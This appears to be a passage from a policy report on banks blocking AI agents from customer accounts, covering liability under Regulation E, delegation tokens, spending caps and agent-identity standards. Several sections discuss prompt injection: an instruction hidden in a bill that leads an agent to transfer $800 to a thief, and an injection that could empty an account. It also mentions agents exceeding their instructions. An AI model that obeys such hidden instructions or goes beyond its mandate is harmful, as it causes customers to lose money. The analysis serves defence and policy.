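These blocks were mostly precautions. Schwab's chief executive said it was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week, which is very few for a company its size. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Axios's sources described agents that phoned call centres or seemed to exceed their instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed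 reports of customers losing money this way.

Some shops and airlines have refused agents too. Amazon blocks Muse and has sent the AI company Perplexity legal demands over the agent in its Comet browser. The Blaze (2026) reports that Kohl's and United Airlines also block outside agents, and that Amazon steers customers towards its own Alexa shopping assistant.

### Reading an account and moving money

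In a read-only connection, the customer authorises a service such as Plaid to fetch balances and transactions for the agent. The agent doesn't need the customer's password, and it can't make a transfer because the connection doesn't cover transfers. Schwab plans to build its connection on MCP. The read-only limit comes from the permissions Schwab sets on its own servers, not from the protocol, so it holds whatever the agent's model outputs.

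Read-only access limits an agent's power less than it might seem to. The agent can still find a savings account with a better rate and tell the customer exactly how to move the money. The customer then has to make the transfer, which takes a few minutes and gives them a chance to notice a mistake. Read-only access also puts privacy at risk. A bank statement shows where someone works, whom they pay and perhaps which clinic they visit, and an agent that can also send messages could leak all of that.

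US law doesn't yet settle who has a right to such a connection. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, required banks to share account data free of charge with third parties that the customer authorises. Bank trade groups sued, and a court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. In August 2026, the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. According to National Law Review, two of the open questions are whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's representative. The answers could decide whether an AI agent has a right to access or needs the bank's permission.

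### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an *unauthorised* transfer. According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, this is a transfer that someone else starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or password to, unless the customer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given, and the customer is fully liable for those transfers.

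The cap on a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem. According to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a customer who tells the bank about a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about the loss owes at most $50. After that the cap is $500. If the customer still hasn't reported the problem 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, there is no cap for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

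Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank password so that it can pay household bills, and $800 goes to a stranger:

| How it happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent picked the wrong payee by mistake | The customer |
| The same mistake, after the customer had told the bank to stop accepting the agent | The bank |
| A thief hacked the agent's developer, stole the password and made the transfer | The bank, except for up to $50 if the customer reports it promptly |
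| A thief hid an instruction in a bill, and the agent made the transfer | Unsettled |

Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, if a hacker steals a customer's login from a company the customer had shared it with, the hacker's transfers are unauthorised, so the bank bears most of the loss. The guidance dates from 2021 and doesn't mention AI agents, but the situation is the same when the login is stolen from a company that provides one.

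Prompt injection is harder to classify under Regulation E. The thief never holds the password, and the transfer comes from an agent that the customer gave it to. A bank could argue that the agent was like a co-worker who exceeded their authority. The customer could reply that a criminal started the transfer by fraud. Regulation E also uses the word "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If a company runs the agent, a court might treat that company as the person, but if the customer runs it on their own laptop, there may be no other person, and the transfer may count as the customer's.

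The banks' new terms can't override any of this because, according to the CFPB, an agreement can't take away rights that the law gives a consumer. The terms change little for an agent's ordinary mistakes, since the customer was probably already liable for those. But TechRadar reads them as making customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. That part should be unenforceable when a hacker has stolen the login.

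The rules for credit cards are different. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute some purchases. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, so the company with the invoice agent would have to rely on its contract with the bank.

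### Security, deposits and the customer's choice

The main security concern is that an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and its actions look like the customer's in the bank's records. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, adds that a single successful prompt injection could empty an account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes the institute as saying that models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough".

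Even a low rate of successful attacks matters when banks have so many customers. In the tests described earlier, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. But if ten million people each connected an equally resistant agent to their bank account, and each agent met one attack, about 9,000 attacks would succeed. Many agents run on weaker models, and a criminal can try more than once.

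Banks also stand to lose money if agents move customers' deposits to alternatives that pay more interest. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while the alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year and could earn at least $330. Most people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it every night. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. At a gap of 3.2 percentage points, that corresponds to roughly $1.5 trillion in deposits.

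Regulators have their own reasons to worry about this. Banks fund loans with cheap deposits, and if thousands of agents reacted to the same bad news within minutes, they could start or worsen a bank run. But an ordinary customer who earns $320 more a year isn't harmed.

In a post that The Blaze reproduces, the technology investor David Sacks argues that most of the activity the banks detected was people sharing their own logins, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. He wants banks to support agents that act on a user's instructions, and cites American Express, which Muse users can connect to, with the option to limit or end the connection later. But he calls read-only access a sensible interim step and wants banks to be careful with full access.

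Both motives are probably real, but they would lead banks to act differently once they can identify an agent and cap its spending. A bank that cares only about security should then be willing to let the agent make payments, while a bank that wants to keep its deposits would still have a reason to refuse, at least for transfers to competitors. The evidence so far is mixed. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which suggests it expects to allow agent payments. JPMorgan has given no date for direct access and is building its own cash-sweeping tool, Smart Cash.

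### Recognising an agent and its mandate

Banks already have ways to let one person act for another. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer could appoint a delegate, who got a separate username and password. Some delegates could only view the account, while others could also make transactions, and the customer could end the arrangement by telling the bank. A customer who gives an AI agent their own password can't limit what the agent does, and has to change the password to cut off its access.

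*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for software. The proposal builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind the "log in with" buttons on many websites, and uses three signed tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its properties and limits. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

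With this system, the household agent could pay an electricity bill as follows:

1. The customer signs a delegation token for the agent. It covers payments to the electricity company of up to $100 a month, until the end of March.
2. The agent sends the bank its tokens and a request to pay $80.
3. The bank checks the signatures and the expiry date, and checks that the customer hasn't revoked the delegation.
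4. It compares the payment with the mandate. A transfer to a stranger would fail here, even if a hidden instruction had fooled the agent.
5. The bank records the payment together with the agent's identity and the mandate it relied on.

In the dispute over the $800, the record would show whether the agent had acted within its mandate or the bank had failed to enforce it.

The tokens can't show that the customer understood what they were signing, or that the agent will make good choices within its mandate. For example, an agent allowed to buy groceries can still buy the wrong ones. Banks also can't easily verify that an agent runs on the model its developer named. This matters less when the mandate is tight, because the bank enforces the limit whichever model sent the request.

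Banks can already limit agents without a new identity system. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood offers agents accounts with separate funds, spending limits and a kill switch. The customer still bears the risk, but if an account holds $500 and the agent can't borrow or transfer in more money, the customer can lose at most $500.

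### The state of the standards

Several groups are working on agent identity, but there is no common standard yet. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, was still collecting views on AI agents. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that two bank trade groups asked NIST for voluntary guidance that doesn't favour any technology. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* says the trade groups also wanted a "nutrition label" for agents and guides that help a bank tell which system is acting, what it may do and what records exist. NIST doesn't regulate banks, so its guidance would matter only if banks and developers adopted it or a regulator required it.

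Singapore's financial regulator plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that agents can make transactions securely. Its managing director has urged people not to give agents their account details until it is in place. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. Such a signal wouldn't by itself prove what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

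Agents also need a reason to identify themselves. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, only those that imitate human shoppers get through. Identification is more likely to spread if a company gives identified agents something better than a borrowed password, such as a payment connection with a clear limit.

*Agentic AI Payments*, a January 2026 paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, described new federal rules as unlikely in the short term and suggested that the industry write its own, as the card networks did. The networks promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments, which is more than the law requires, and charge merchants fees that help to pay for it. But that promise doesn't help a customer whose agent made a mistake if the payment counts as authorised.

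### Public rules on access

Sharkey and colleagues proposed a more general rule in 2023. The amount of auditing would depend on a system's capabilities and affordances, and any expansion of its affordances would require an audit. Giving an existing model internet access or a payment key would then need a review, just as releasing a new model would.

The incidents of summer 2026 support the idea. The UK AI Security Institute has since applied it internally on a small scale by requiring a reason before an agent gets internet access.

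Applying the rule everywhere would be much harder, because a shop owner can widen an agent's access with one click on a permission request, and no auditor could review every such click. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as access to live financial systems, other people's personal data or industrial equipment. Someone would also have to be responsible for noticing when an agent crosses that threshold. This would often have to be the company using the agent, since the model's developer may never find out.

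The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The safety and security chapter lists a model's affordances, alongside its capabilities and propensities, as possible sources of systemic risk. Examples of affordances include the level of human oversight and access to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. A developer that signs the code must update its risk report on a model if the model's affordances change materially, for instance because it gains new tools. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues wanted, although the developer does the assessment itself.

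The code is voluntary. It gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing those duties. Meta, which makes Muse, declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The bigger gap is that these duties fall on the model's developer, whose report may not cover a new tool that a bank or shop gives the model.

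The UK AI Security Institute proposes that governments also monitor the tools. Figures like Stein's count of payment servers could help a regulator decide where to look next. Monitoring doesn't stop anything, but it needs no cooperation from the companies that train models.

### Open weights, home-run agents and less careful services

Models that anyone can download affect some of these limits more than others. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't see or remove the tools people connect to the model. An auditor would therefore have to examine the model before release and assume that somebody will eventually give it every kind of access. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such risk still have to assess it, but they can't do much about what they learn after release. Tool monitoring works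 about as well as before, because an MCP server can serve any model. A bank's payment limit also works as before, because the bank checks the payment request rather than the model's weights.

Scaffolds that people run on their own computers, like OpenClaw, are harder to control. No auditor will visit the private users who expand their agents' access, and tool monitoring misses the scripts those agents write. Bank blocks also become less reliable, because an agent making payments in the customer's usual browser, on the customer's own machine, may look much like the customer. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and stop such transactions, but outsiders can't count the ones they miss. A cap on each payment, or a short delay before a new payee gets any money, would still work because it applies whether the customer or the agent makes the payment.

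A bank's refusal to let agents handle money has the least effect when customers can move to competitors that ask fewer questions. A customer who wants an agent to handle their money can already go to Wells Fargo or open an agent account at Robinhood. They can also move money into cryptocurrency, where an agent can hold the key itself. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may choose new payment systems with fewer protections, and that customers could gain at first but lose later. The original bank can delay or question the transfer out, but it can't control what the agent does with the money afterward.

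A public rule can close this gap within one country by holding every service to the same standard, though a service abroad may ignore it. It also matters who pays for mistakes. If the customer bears the loss, a careless bank or agent developer can attract business at little cost to itself. If the company bears the loss, it has a reason to check mandates and cap payments even without a detailed rule. The US government hasn't yet decided who should pay. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI developers should be liable for what they build. When a senator later asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, she declined to take a position.
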